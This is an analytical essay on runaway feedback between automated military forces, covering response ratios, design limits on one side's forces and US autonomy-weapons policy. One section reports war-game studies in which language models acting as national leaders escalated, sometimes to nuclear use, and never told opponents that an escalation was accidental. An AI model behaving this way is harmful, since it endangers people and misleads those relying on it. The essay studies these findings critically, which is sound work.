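The Forge accepts this result but argues that drones also create a moral hazard, since commanders take more risks when no crew is in danger. In a branching process, a milder response lowers the branching number n, while bolder commanders cause more first incidents. Suppose drones reduce n from 0.8 to 0.6. Each first incident then produces an average of 2.5 events, including itself, instead of five, so first incidents would have to double to bring the total back to its earlier level. If drones reduced n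 from 1.1 to 0.9, they would make a runaway impossible, however many first incidents their owners caused.

Iran's shooting down of a US Global Hawk drone in 2019 is some evidence for both effects, since the use of a drone may have made the attack more likely and the response milder. According to The Forge, Iran was more willing to fire because the aircraft had no crew, which is plausible but hard to verify. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly because he thought it disproportionate. The United States instead carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries.

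These findings may not apply to automated responses. Lin-Greenberg's decision-makers could take into account that nobody had died. Software that returns fire at the source of a missile will respond to the loss of a drone and the loss of a crewed aircraft in the same way, unless its designers program it to distinguish between them. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones might therefore lower the response ratio when people decide how to retaliate, but not when software does.

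### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run hundreds of simulated crises with language models in place of human players, and record every move. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, simulated eight invented nations interacting over 14 turns. In each simulation, a single model controlled all eight nations, choosing each one's actions every turn from 27 options that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The study tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three starting scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack, and a neutral one with no initial conflict.

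Rivera and colleagues found that all five models showed some escalation, often sudden and hard to predict. Most escalated even in the neutral scenario. The nations tended to arm against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. All five models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The study scored the severity of the actions but did not measure a response ratio. A rising score, like rising arms budgets, can have two explanations. A nation may escalate because others did on the previous turn (k in Richardson's equations) or because the model tends to choose forceful actions whatever the others do (g). Escalation from a neutral start suggests that g played some part.

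Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reduced the setting to two nuclear powers and used newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, and each could announce one action and take another. The models saw descriptions of the actions, while Payne scored each action on a scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

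Threats usually failed to make the other side de-escalate. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include warnings as well as strikes. After the use of tactical nuclear weapons, the rate was 18% according to the main text but 14% (4 of 28 cases) according to the appendix. Conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") worked in 77 of 285 cases. Models de-escalated only by reducing their attacks, and none ever chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

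Three games in the same scenario, which tested alliance loyalties, show how much the outcome can depend on which models are paired. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling (a score of 125) in 40 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575, a nuclear attack on a military base in the opponent's homeland. Claude and Gemini reached 850, a threat to destroy major cities. With only one game per pair, part of the difference may be chance, but the results fit the idea that testing one side alone can't predict how the two will interact.

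A model's behaviour in one setting was also a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. GPT-5.2's actions scored an average of 78 in games without a deadline and 200 in games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. The games with deadlines also had different stories, with more threats to national survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and story. Either way, a response ratio measured in calm conditions could be far too low for a crisis.

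Payne did not estimate a response ratio. The de-escalation rates measure how often an opponent did less, but not by how much, and they don't distinguish a repeated action from a much stronger one. R would also depend on the scale used to score actions. A change of units would not affect it, but stretching some parts of the scale more than others would. For example, a move from nuclear signalling to a nuclear demonstration doubles the score from 125 to 250, but on a list numbered from 1 to 30 it is a step from 21 to 23, an increase of about 10%.

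The rules of the game also influenced the responses. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game. A model that kept escalating further than its opponent may have been playing to win, so we can't tell how it would respond in a setting where restraint brought better results.

Accidents in the simulation make it possible to estimate the response despite the identification problem. When a side took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the program would replace it with one that was one to three steps higher. Only the affected side knew that this was unintended. Such an accident changes one side's action for a reason that doesn't also affect the other side, and data on arms budgets rarely include changes of this kind. A researcher could select the turns on which the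 same model intended the same action at the same level of risk, and compare how the opponent responded with and without an accident. Only 46 turns had accidents, too few for a precise estimate, but Payne has published the full results, and a larger tournament could produce more accidents.

These accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and the models handled them badly. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts invited it to consider doing so. Opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. In two games, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions that accidents escalated to all-out nuclear war. Payne compares the misinterpretation to the human error that Kanwisher described.

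*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a much larger scale but without an opponent. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to every model five times and received about 380,000 answers.

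In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Adding sentences about national survival and nuclear strikes increased the rate for three models.

The benchmark can't be used to measure a response ratio because nobody replies to the model's choice, but it does give evidence of how much responses vary. All five answers agreed on 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. If a model had the same chance of giving its most common answer on every prompt, full agreement on 43% would imply that at least four answers agreed on about 83%. The observed 67% suggests that the models were consistent on some prompts and close to random on others. Part of the variation may come from the order of the options, which Jensen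 and colleagues shuffled every time.

Such inconsistency matters because widely varying responses can produce rare but very large exchanges in Fradkov's model of sanctions, even if the average response is mild. The wording of the task may matter too. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A response ratio estimated from prompts in one language might therefore be wrong for a system that uses another.

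Estimates for people can't simply be applied to models either. Payne describes an earlier war game by Lamparth and colleagues, set in a US–China crisis, in which language models chose significantly more aggressive actions than national-security experts did. All of these experiments test political decisions that a model makes after writing out its reasons. A program that controls interceptors may contain no language model and may respond in milliseconds, so its response ratio has to be measured by testing that program.

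### The search for a real exchange

The Forge presents real incidents as examples of automated systems driving escalation, but in the incidents between opponents, people still made the decisions to attack or retaliate.

Of these incidents, the one on 10 February 2018 most resembled a feedback loop. An armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria, and Israel shot it down and attacked the airbase it had come from. During this attack, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel then struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus, and the exchange ended after Russia intervened.

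Israel acted, Syria responded and Israel acted again, which makes one round trip. Dividing the size of Israel's second strike by the size of its first would give a rough value of R for that trip, without comparing Israeli and Syrian weapons. But it would be a single observation of an exchange in which Israeli leaders ordered the retaliation and Russia had time to step in, so it would be weak evidence about two forces that respond within seconds.

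Accidents with automation on only one side reveal even less about the loop. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, which had the automated Aegis defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Like the two Patriot accidents of 2003, this is evidence about false alarms and how people use automated systems under pressure, but not about how a second automated system would have responded.

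A useful record would have to show that software chose the responses on both sides, and that each response caused the next rather than both having a common cause. It would also need accurate times from both sides' logs. The war between Russia and Ukraine is an obvious place to look because both use drones and electronic jamming on a large scale, but the number of systems in use doesn't show whether any of them responded to each other automatically in a loop.

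Some loops may also be too ordinary to attract attention. If a radio automatically changes frequency to escape jamming and a jammer automatically follows it, each responds to the other without a human decision, but the power of the two transmitters limits how far the exchange can grow. More dangerous systems might react to each other a few times and then stop, as chains of responses do when the branching number is below 1. Two forces could therefore go through several such exchanges before anyone recognised them as feedback.

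## Limits that one side can build into its own forces

Nobody has measured the loop gain between two automated forces, so A's designers have to choose limits that work against a range of possible opponents. Because the loop gain, R, is the product of the two response ratios, the designers can keep it below 1 without B's cooperation if they know an upper bound on B's ratio. If B never returns more than 2 units for each unit it receives, A has to keep its ratio below 0.5. If the bound is 10, A's limit falls to 0.1. When B's responses aren't proportional to what it receives, the small-gain theorem applies, and the bound has to cover B's largest response per unit at any level of provocation.

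This works only between two sides. If B and a third force escalate against each other without limit, A can't stop them by lowering its own ratio.

The table starts from the runaway pair with a = b = 1 per second and k = l = 1.2, which has a loop gain of 1.44 and doubles its activity every 3.5 seconds. Only A's designers make changes. The last column gives the settled engagements per minute on each side, assuming each side's own provocation would by itself sustain one per minute.

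| Change to A | A's response ratio | Loop gain R | Growth rate p (per second) | Disturbance | Settled levels, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.44 | +0.20 | doubles in 3.5 s | none |
| k cut to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.02 | halves in 34 s | 45 and 55 |
| k cut to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 | −0.15 | halves in 4.6 s | 5.7 and 7.9 |
| a raised to 2 | 0.6 | 0.72 | −0.20 | halves in 3.5 s | 5.7 and 7.9 |
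| k cut to 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.50 | −0.29 | halves in 2.4 s | 2.9 and 4.4 |

Cutting k to 0.8 makes the pair stable, but few commanders would call it safe, because a disturbance takes about 50 seconds to shrink to 37% of its size and a small steady provocation leads to about 100 engagements per minute in total.

Halving k and doubling a give the same loop gain, but doubling a makes the disturbance fade sooner because A stands down faster. Doubling a helps only if k stays the same. In a program that moves towards a target level, a faster setting raises k and a by the same factor and leaves R at 1.44, so the designers also have to lower the target.

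### How much margin

With k at 0.8, the pair becomes unstable if B's true ratio is 1.25 instead of 1.2, an error of only 4%. A loop's gain margin is the factor by which its gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable, and a common rule of thumb in control engineering is a margin of at least 2. The likely errors suggest a similar margin for automated forces. Suppose B's ratio could be 25% higher than A's analysts think, and each side's sensors could overstate the other's activity by 15%. Together these errors would multiply the loop gain by 1.25 × 1.15 × 1.15, or 1.65. A pair designed for R = 0.6 would then be almost exactly at the stability boundary. A pair designed for R = 0.5 would reach 0.83, and a disturbance would still halve within eight seconds.

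A margin of 2 therefore means a ratio of about 0.42 for A on the test pair, and 0.25 against an opponent whose ratio could be as high as 2.

This margin protects against errors in the average response but may not cover wide variation around it. In Fradkov's model of sanctions, average ratios of 0.42 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7, give a value of 1.28 for his second criterion, so rare exchanges could still become very large.

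### Limiting the size of a response

Suppose A's ratio is 1.2 because its software answers one event in ten with a salvo of twelve interceptors and does not respond to the other nine. A cap of five interceptors per response lowers the ratio to 0.5 and the loop gain to 0.6, so the exchange dies out. But if A answers every event with one or two interceptors, averaging 1.2, the same cap changes nothing. Designers therefore need to know the distribution of response sizes to predict how a cap will change R.

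Whether a cap on each response works also depends on how the software counts events. If jamming makes each of B's aircraft appear as two tracks, A sends two salvos of five where it should send one. A's ratio rises to 1.0 and the loop gain to 1.2, so the runaway returns. The same happens if the software is allowed to fire again at a contact it has already answered.

### Ignoring small provocations

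A dead zone keeps weak signals, including weak false alarms, from starting an exchange. Its effect on larger exchanges depends on how the software responds to activity above the threshold. Suppose A ignores B's activity below two engagements per minute. If A answers only the excess, at 1.2(y − 2), and both sides start at the same level, the exchange dies out from any level below six. If A answers the full amount as soon as B passes two, the exchange grows without limit from any starting level above about two. Answering only the excess is therefore much safer, although the two rules look alike in a specification.

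Beyond the boundary, the dead zone no longer helps, and activity grows at 0.2 per second, as if A had no limit. Several small signals can together push an exchange past the boundary. For example, A's software may respond to a group of civilian aircraft as a provocation, even if each aircraft alone would be too minor to trigger a response.

### Limiting responses per minute

If A's software can respond at most ten times a minute, B's activity is limited too, because B reacts to what A does. If each side starts at one engagement per minute, A reaches its limit after about 12 seconds, and B then settles at 12 per minute, 1.2 times A's rate. This doesn't require B's agreement, but it does depend on B reducing its activity when A does less.

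The growth rate below the limit doesn't change, and this makes a generous limit deceptive. At 0.2 per second, activity reaches 100 times its starting level in:

ln(100)/0.2 = 23 seconds

Doubling that ceiling would add only 3.5 seconds. A ceiling therefore limits the damage per minute, but it gives people time to think only after the climb, and only if A can bear the exchange at its upper level. If a supervisor steps in after three minutes, A has carried out about 29 engagements with a limit of ten a minute, or about 270 with a limit of 100.

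A's software will also stay at the limit indefinitely, since nothing in the rule makes it stop.

### Waiting before responding

A hold time slows the growth without changing R. If A alone waits 20 seconds before each response, the exchange between the test pair doubles every 42 seconds, but A may lose weapons while it waits. A would have to wait about 26 seconds to keep growth to tenfold during a supervisory delay of three minutes. It would have to wait about 190 seconds for supervisors to control the exchange by gradual adjustment, with the safety factor used earlier. That wait is longer than the supervisory delay itself, so A might as well ask the supervisors before each response.

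The wait can also remove false alarms, but only if the software checks again at the end of it. In the strait, A's four drones had turned back within 15 seconds. If B's network had waited 20 seconds and checked again, it would have detected them leaving and sent nothing. Without the second check, it would still have sent six interceptors after them, only later. A second check, like better sensors, does little once an exchange is under way.

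### Letting alerts expire

Automatic expiry adds decay to a force that would otherwise stay on alert until an officer resets it. If each provocation raises A's activity at a rate k and the effect lasts D seconds, A's response ratio is kD. Suppose A is the side that never stands down, with k = l = 0.1 and b = 1 per second. An expiry time of D makes the loop gain 0.01D, so any time below 100 seconds stabilises the pair, and 50 seconds gives a margin of 2. In the faster test pair, shortening A's alerts from one second to half a second has the same effect as raising a to 2.

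The rule fails if every new event restarts the timer for the whole alert. With an event every ten seconds, a 50-second timer never runs out, and A stays at full alert for as long as the exchange lasts. The software has to let each event's contribution expire separately.

A can program expiry only into its own force. If B never stands down and reacts with l = 1.2, B's response ratio has no upper bound. Activity then grows at 0.37 per second, faster than in the original runaway, even if A cuts its k to 0.42. A then has to rely on limits that don't depend on B's ratio.

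### A budget that a person has to renew

One such limit is a cap on total engagements. Suppose A's software may carry out ten engagements and must then stop until a person authorises more. In the test pair, A reaches the cap after 24 seconds, when its activity is about 120 times the starting level. B's activity then halves every 0.7 seconds, and B finishes with twelve engagements. If B's true ratio were 4, it might finish with around forty, but A would still stop at ten. A can enforce this cap using only its own launch log, whereas limiting its response ratio also requires a correct count of B's activity.

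The budget must cover the whole force. Twenty launchers with ten engagements each have a budget of 200.

The budget is weakest at renewal. A supervisor who sees it run out at the height of an exchange will feel pressure to renew it, much as the Patriot operator in 2003 accepted the classification on his screen, and renewing at once lets the runaway continue. If the software blocks renewal for ten seconds, B's activity falls below one engagement every three hours, provided B stands down when A is silent. Even if the linear runaway then restarted from that level, it would take nearly another minute to climb back to its earlier height.

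A budget and a limit on responses per minute work well together. With at most ten responses a minute and a budget of 30, A's software can act for just over three minutes before it stops, which is about the time its supervisors need.

### A cut-off that someone can reach in time

An order to stop everything must take effect before activity has grown too far. If supervisors need three minutes and can accept tenfold growth, the growth rate must be at most 0.013 per second. A could reach that rate by cutting k to 0.85, but cutting it slightly further, to just below 0.83, would prevent runaway growth altogether. A cut-off is therefore best used to protect against wrong estimates in a pair of forces that the designers already expect to be stable.

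The supervisory delay also depends on how many systems one person watches. In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional commission that an approval button alone doesn't show control. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), she questioned whether one person supervising several AI systems could spot an error and step in before harm occurred. If an operator needs ten seconds for each system and watches six, the last one may wait a minute. In the test pair, growth is sevenfold after ten seconds and 163,000-fold after a minute.

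The order also has to reach A's force. If B jams the link, A's software can either continue without supervision or stop when it loses contact. Stopping is safer for the feedback loop, but it lets B switch off A's force by jamming the link.

### The limits compared

In this table, each limit applies to A alone in the test pair, and both sides start at one engagement per minute. The cap applies to the version of A that fires salvos of twelve.

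| Limit on A | Loop gain R | Growth rate (per second) | Effect on false alarms | How the exchange ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 interceptors per response | 0.60 | −0.23 | Same number, smaller responses | Dies out |
| Dead zone of 2 per minute, then only the excess | 0 for small disturbances, 1.44 for large ones | +0.2 above the boundary | Ignores weak ones | Dies out if both start below 6 |
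| At most 10 responses per minute | 1.44 below the limit | +0.2 below the limit | None | Stays at 10 for A and 12 for B |
| Hold of 20 s, then a second look | 1.44 if the provocation lasts | +0.017 | Ignores those that clear within 20 s | No limit |
| Alerts expire in half the time | 0.72 | −0.2 | Each keeps A active for half as long | Dies out |
| Budget of 10 engagements | 1.44 until spent | +0.2 until spent | None | A stops after 24 s |
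| Supervisor's cut-off after 10 s | 1.44 until used | +0.2 until used | None | Fades from 7.4 times the starting level |

Designers should probably combine these limits. Smaller responses and shorter alerts prevent a runaway if A's estimate of B is right. A budget still limits A's part in a runaway that starts because the estimate was wrong.

### Measuring one's own response function

A's engineers can measure their own k/a and a with steady simulated inputs, without knowing anything about B. The force may have a threshold, so they have to repeat the test at many input levels and keep the largest ratio. They can measure the reaction time by applying a sudden step in the input.

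Tests with steady inputs miss rules that react to events, such as a sharp turn. In a second, closed-loop test, the engineers connect their software to a simulated opponent whose response ratio they can set, start a small disturbance and see whether it dies out. They then raise the opponent's ratio until the disturbance no longer dies out. If this happens at 2.4, A's ratio in that kind of exchange is 1/2.4, or 0.42, and commanders have a direct measure of how aggressive an opponent the force can face. Running two copies of A's software against each other is easier but shows only whether A is stable against itself.

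The number of trials needed depends on how much A's responses vary. If they have a standard deviation of 0.7, the engineers need about 190 independent trials to know the average to within 0.1 at 95% confidence. Rare, large responses take far more trials to rule out. A salvo of 100 interceptors that occurs once in 1,000 events adds 0.1 to the average ratio, and ruling out that frequency at the same confidence would take 3,000 trials without such a salvo. The engineers can run that many trials quickly in simulation but not in live exercises, so they depend on how well the simulation reproduces real sensors.

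They must also repeat the tests in every alert mode, because the force may respond more strongly in a crisis than in peacetime.

None of these tests gives a bound on B's ratio. A's analysts can study B's equipment and past incidents, but they learn from quiet patrols only how B reacts to small disturbances, and provoking B to learn more could start the exchange they want to prevent. B's stock of interceptors limits the total it can fire but doesn't limit how many it fires for each one it meets. At best, the analysts can estimate the probability that a bound holds. If they think there is a 5% chance that B's ratio exceeds 2.4, a ratio of 0.42 for A leaves a 5% chance that the pair is unstable.

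### Rules that learn or change

Learned software makes it harder for A to know even how its own forces will respond. Military Times reported that Joseph Chapa, a former US officer who studies military ethics, told the same congressional commission that relatively small changes in inputs can substantially change the outputs of statistical AI systems. If A's engineers test ten levels of provocation and find a ratio below 0.42 at each, the ratio could still be much higher at an untested level between two of them. A hand-written rule with a known formula doesn't have this problem.

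Updates can also use up the margin gradually. If each one raises A's response ratio by 10%, which might pass unnoticed in a single comparison, eight updates more than double it. B's updates have the same effect on the loop gain, and A won't know when they happen.

The remedy for A's half is to measure again after every change and to keep measuring in service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and includes early-stage projects and tools that aren't weapons. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that such monitoring will happen. Military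 Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports from the same audit that 29 of 64 planned steps towards responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. In February, the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Designers can make some limits independent of what the software learns by putting them in a separate, simple program between the learned system and the weapons. This program counts launches and blocks any that would exceed the limit per minute or the launch budget. Engineers can test it once and leave it unchanged when the learned system changes. It can also enforce a response ratio, but only as accurately as the sensors count B's activity.

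### What the US directive requires

The main US rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives January 2023 as the latest revision, and on 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 text as the rule in force. The update may have been late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without publicity.

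The 2023 text sets no limit on response ratio, response size, responses per minute or hold time, and it includes no dead zone. A general policy for many kinds of weapon would hardly set such numbers, but it also doesn't require developers to set them for each system. Its closest provision to a budget requires a system to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area that match its commanders' intentions, and otherwise to end the engagement or request further input from the operator. In a runaway, each engagement may last only seconds and stay within the permitted area, so a force could meet this requirement every time while the number of engagements doubled every 3.5 seconds.

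The directive does cover the cut-off. It requires that operators have clear procedures to deactivate a system's functions, and it defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one that lets them end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In the models' terms, this sets a limit on e^(pT), but the directive gives developers no method for estimating p or T. If the supervisor needs a minute to intervene, no stop button would meet this requirement for the test pair.

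Its testing rules come closest to addressing the feedback problem. Developers must show that a system works as expected "against adaptive adversaries", and must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour. They must also test each new or revised operating state, and changes to how the system moves between states may require new operational tests of the whole system. A careful test team could take these rules as a reason to run closed-loop trials and check that alerts expire, but a team could also comply using scripted attacks, because the text doesn't require a simulated opponent that responds automatically.

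A runaway might also not count as the kind of harm that the directive aims to prevent. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't intend as targets. In the strait, every aircraft that B's interceptors fired at belonged to the opposing force and matched a rule that B's commanders had approved. The commanders may therefore have intended every individual target, even though they didn't intend the scale of the exchange.

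Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include several systems that could react fastest to an opponent. Operator-supervised weapons that target equipment to defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones don't need this review. Neither do systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which could include some jammers. Both groups must still follow the testing rules. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber capabilities at all. Exempting defensive systems makes sense because they have to act quickly and usually fire at missiles or drones, but the loop gain doesn't depend on whether a response is defensive.

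A newer US targeting doctrine, which the military approved in April 2026 but has not published, may lead to faster responses. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV's republication of a story by Bloomberg, which reviewed the doctrine, it envisions AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today a human initiates them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice does shift this way, people would intervene mainly through the cut-off, and the supervisory delay would matter more than it does when they approve each response.

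The June memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Like the directive, it sets no time limit for the correction to work.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the rules should treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would suit the feedback problem because the response ratio is a property of the whole network. Measuring how many interceptors the network sends requires testing the software that dispatches them, since a test of one interceptor can show only whether it hits its target. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days and requests plans for an AI test range, either of which could include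 trials of two automated forces against each other.

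## What the limits cost in defence, and what agreements could add

If an attack is real, limits on A's responses weaken its defence. Suppose ten missiles arrive together and each interceptor stops its target four times out of five. With a cap of five interceptors per response, six missiles get through on average, compared with two if A sends ten. A also loses lives and weapons by waiting. Altmann and Sauer want a ban on autonomous weapons, but they accept that a force that doesn't wait for an operator has a clear tactical advantage over one that does.

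### What a few seconds are worth

Lanchester's square law gives a rough estimate of what a side loses by waiting. Suppose A and B have 100 drones each, and each drone destroys an average of 0.01 enemy drones per second. If both open fire together, neither gains an advantage. If A holds fire for 20 seconds, it loses 20 drones, and B then wins a fight to the end with √(100² − 80²) = 60 drones left. This number, L, measures A's extra loss from waiting. Even a one-second wait gives an L of 14, because a small early lead in an even fight keeps growing.

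In return, waiting gives false alarms time to clear. Suppose they clear at random after ten seconds on average, so that a share 1 − e^(−T/10) clears within a hold of T seconds. If A answers a false alarm, its answer leads to 1/(1 − n) events on average, including the answer itself, where n is the branching number. If each event costs A as much as ten drones, the total cost is F = 10/(1 − n). When a share s of all alarms is false, waiting pays if:

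sF(1 − e^(−T/10)) > (1 − s)L

The left side is the expected loss that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected loss that waiting adds in a real attack. The last three columns of the table give the false-alarm share above which each hold time is better than firing at once.

| Hold time T | Drones B has left after a real attack (L) | False alarms that clear | Break-even share, n = 0 | Break-even share, n = 0.8 | Break-even share, n = 0.95 |
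|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14 | 10% | 94% | 75% | 43% |
| 5 s | 31 | 39% | 89% | 61% | 28% |
| 10 s | 44 | 63% | 87% | 58% | 26% |
| 20 s | 60 | 86% | 87% | 58% | 26% |
| 60 s | 92 | 99.8% | 90% | 65% | 31% |

At n = 0.8, A should fire at once if fewer than about 58% of its alarms are false. If the pair is closer to a runaway, waiting becomes the better choice at a much lower share of false alarms, because each mistaken answer leads to more events. A one-second hold is a poor compromise at any n, because it gives up a good part of the battle and clears only one false alarm in ten.

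The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on the political situation. If A's sensors produce one false alarm a month and A expects a real attack once in ten years, 99% of alarms are false, and waiting is the better choice in every row. In a severe crisis, A might expect an attack within about four days. With the same sensors, only 11% of alarms would then be false, and A should fire at once even at n = 0.95. B's commanders would reach the same conclusion, so both sides could drop their hold times at the same time.

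But a crisis also produces more false alarms. At 100 false alarms a month, 92% of all alarms would be false despite the higher risk of attack, and a ten-second wait would again be worthwhile at all three values of n. Whether to wait therefore depends on the false-alarm rate in a crisis.

The answer also depends on how much damage would follow a defeat. If B's surviving drones then did damage worth ten times their own value, the break-even share for a ten-second hold at n = 0.8 would rise from 58% to 93%. A government that expected to lose an island or a fleet might reasonably accept many false responses.

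Designers can preserve more of a force's defence by limiting only the responses that provoke the other side. A could hold back its counterattacks while letting its missile defences act at once. This is harder with drones, because an interceptor flying towards B's drones may look like an attack.

### Caution that the other side doesn't believe

The economist Thomas Schelling described a related problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other, equally afraid, is about to shoot him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

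Suppose a war costs A 40 units if A strikes first and 100 if B does, while peace costs nothing. A does better to hold fire as long as it puts the probability of a strike by B below 40%. Each side starts with a 5% suspicion that the other wants war. It then adds a fraction r of the fear that it attributes to the other side, since a frightened opponent may strike too. The suspicion grows to:

0.05(1 + r + r² + …) = 0.05/(1 − r)

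The result is 25% at r = 0.8, and both sides hold fire. At r = 0.9 it rises to 50%, which gives both a reason to strike even though neither wanted war. Fear also creates a feedback loop, which works through people's beliefs before any software acts.

A's 20-second hold doesn't reduce B's fear if B doesn't know about it. If A announces the hold and B believes it, B has less to fear but also learns that it could attack for 20 seconds without a reply, which in the example would leave B with 60 drones. Announcing a hold is therefore safest when B has one too and each side has good reason to believe the other.

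Swarms make this harder. Altmann and Sauer expect them to strengthen the temptation to attack first, because swarms put no crews at risk, may be cheap, and can overwhelm a defence from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer also say that swarms might threaten nuclear forces or command systems. An attacker might have little confidence in such a strike, but the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed opponents more nervous.

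### Can governments choose their way out?

Richardson's equations treat the reaction coefficients as given, but governments choose them and can foresee the loop. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who was a Pentagon official from 2022 to 2024, makes a version of this objection about nuclear weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026). He notes that many predictions of AI-driven escalation assume that states act against their own interests. Militaries want systems that work, and leaders usually avoid commitments that take the control of escalation out of their hands. The danger might therefore make them more careful.

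The objection is stronger if a strong automatic response might also deter attacks. Suppose ten incidents a year start between A and B, eight of them deliberate probes by B and two of them accidents. At n = 0.8, the ten incidents lead to 50 events. If A announces a stronger automatic response, B may stop probing, but the accidents remain. If the stronger response raises n to 0.95, the two accidents lead to 40 events. At n = 0.97, they would lead to 67. Deterrence therefore helps only while accidents are rare and n stays below 1.

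A deterrent response doesn't have to be fast. According to Horowitz, most accounts suggest that Perimeter, a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, would first check for a reply from the General Staff after detecting an attack. It would pass launch authority to local commanders only if no reply came. Horowitz uses the system to illustrate the risks of machine decisions, and accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Still, leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning. Drone forces could use the same principle if each kept some weapons out of the other's reach.

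The main reply to the choice objection is that states also compete when they choose their rules. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

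The test pair with k = 1.2 and a = 1 shows why restraint may not last. If both sides wait 20 seconds before each response, activity doubles every 80 seconds and grows about fivefold in three minutes. If only A drops its wait, activity doubles every 42 seconds and grows about 20-fold in the same period, and A gains a large advantage in any real battle. If B then drops its wait too, activity doubles every 3.5 seconds. B's decision adds most of the danger, but B has a strong reason to make it once A has dropped its wait.

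B might still keep its wait if it fears a runaway more than a defeat. The contest can favour fast rules without making them inevitable, and the outcome depends on how governments weigh the two risks. Horowitz suggests that autocratic governments may accept more risk from automation because they distrust their own soldiers.

### Horowitz's assessment

Horowitz thinks the pessimists and their critics may both be right, at different stages of a technology's life. At first, people tend to trust a new system more than it deserves, and the danger of automation bias is greatest. Later, perhaps after accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore a warning system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes closer to the system's real performance.

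His central prediction is that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack), the less likely it is to use AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. North Korea or Pakistan might therefore find automation more tempting than the United States does. He also warns that fear of losing a fast conventional war could push states to adopt launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance.

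Horowitz acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to test these claims. The link between confidence and patience is plausible for drone forces too. If A has 150 drones against B's 100 and holds fire for 20 seconds, it still wins, with 83 drones left instead of the 112 it would have kept by firing at once. But two nuclear powers can both be confident of retaliating, whereas A and B can't both outnumber the other by 50%.

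Deciding quickly also helps little when weapons arrive slowly. In the half hour before an intercontinental missile arrives, leaders can look for a second source of evidence. Replying within one second would mainly expose them to false alarms. By this argument, flash wars are a danger only where weapons take effect before people can decide, as in short-range fighting, cyberattacks, jamming or laser attacks.

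This narrows the range of cases considerably, but a fast exchange can also set off a slow one. A cyber exchange might accidentally spread to the networks that control nuclear weapons, and the other side might see the intrusion as preparation for a first strike. Leaders would have half an hour to judge a situation that their software had created in a few seconds.

### Limits that need two parties

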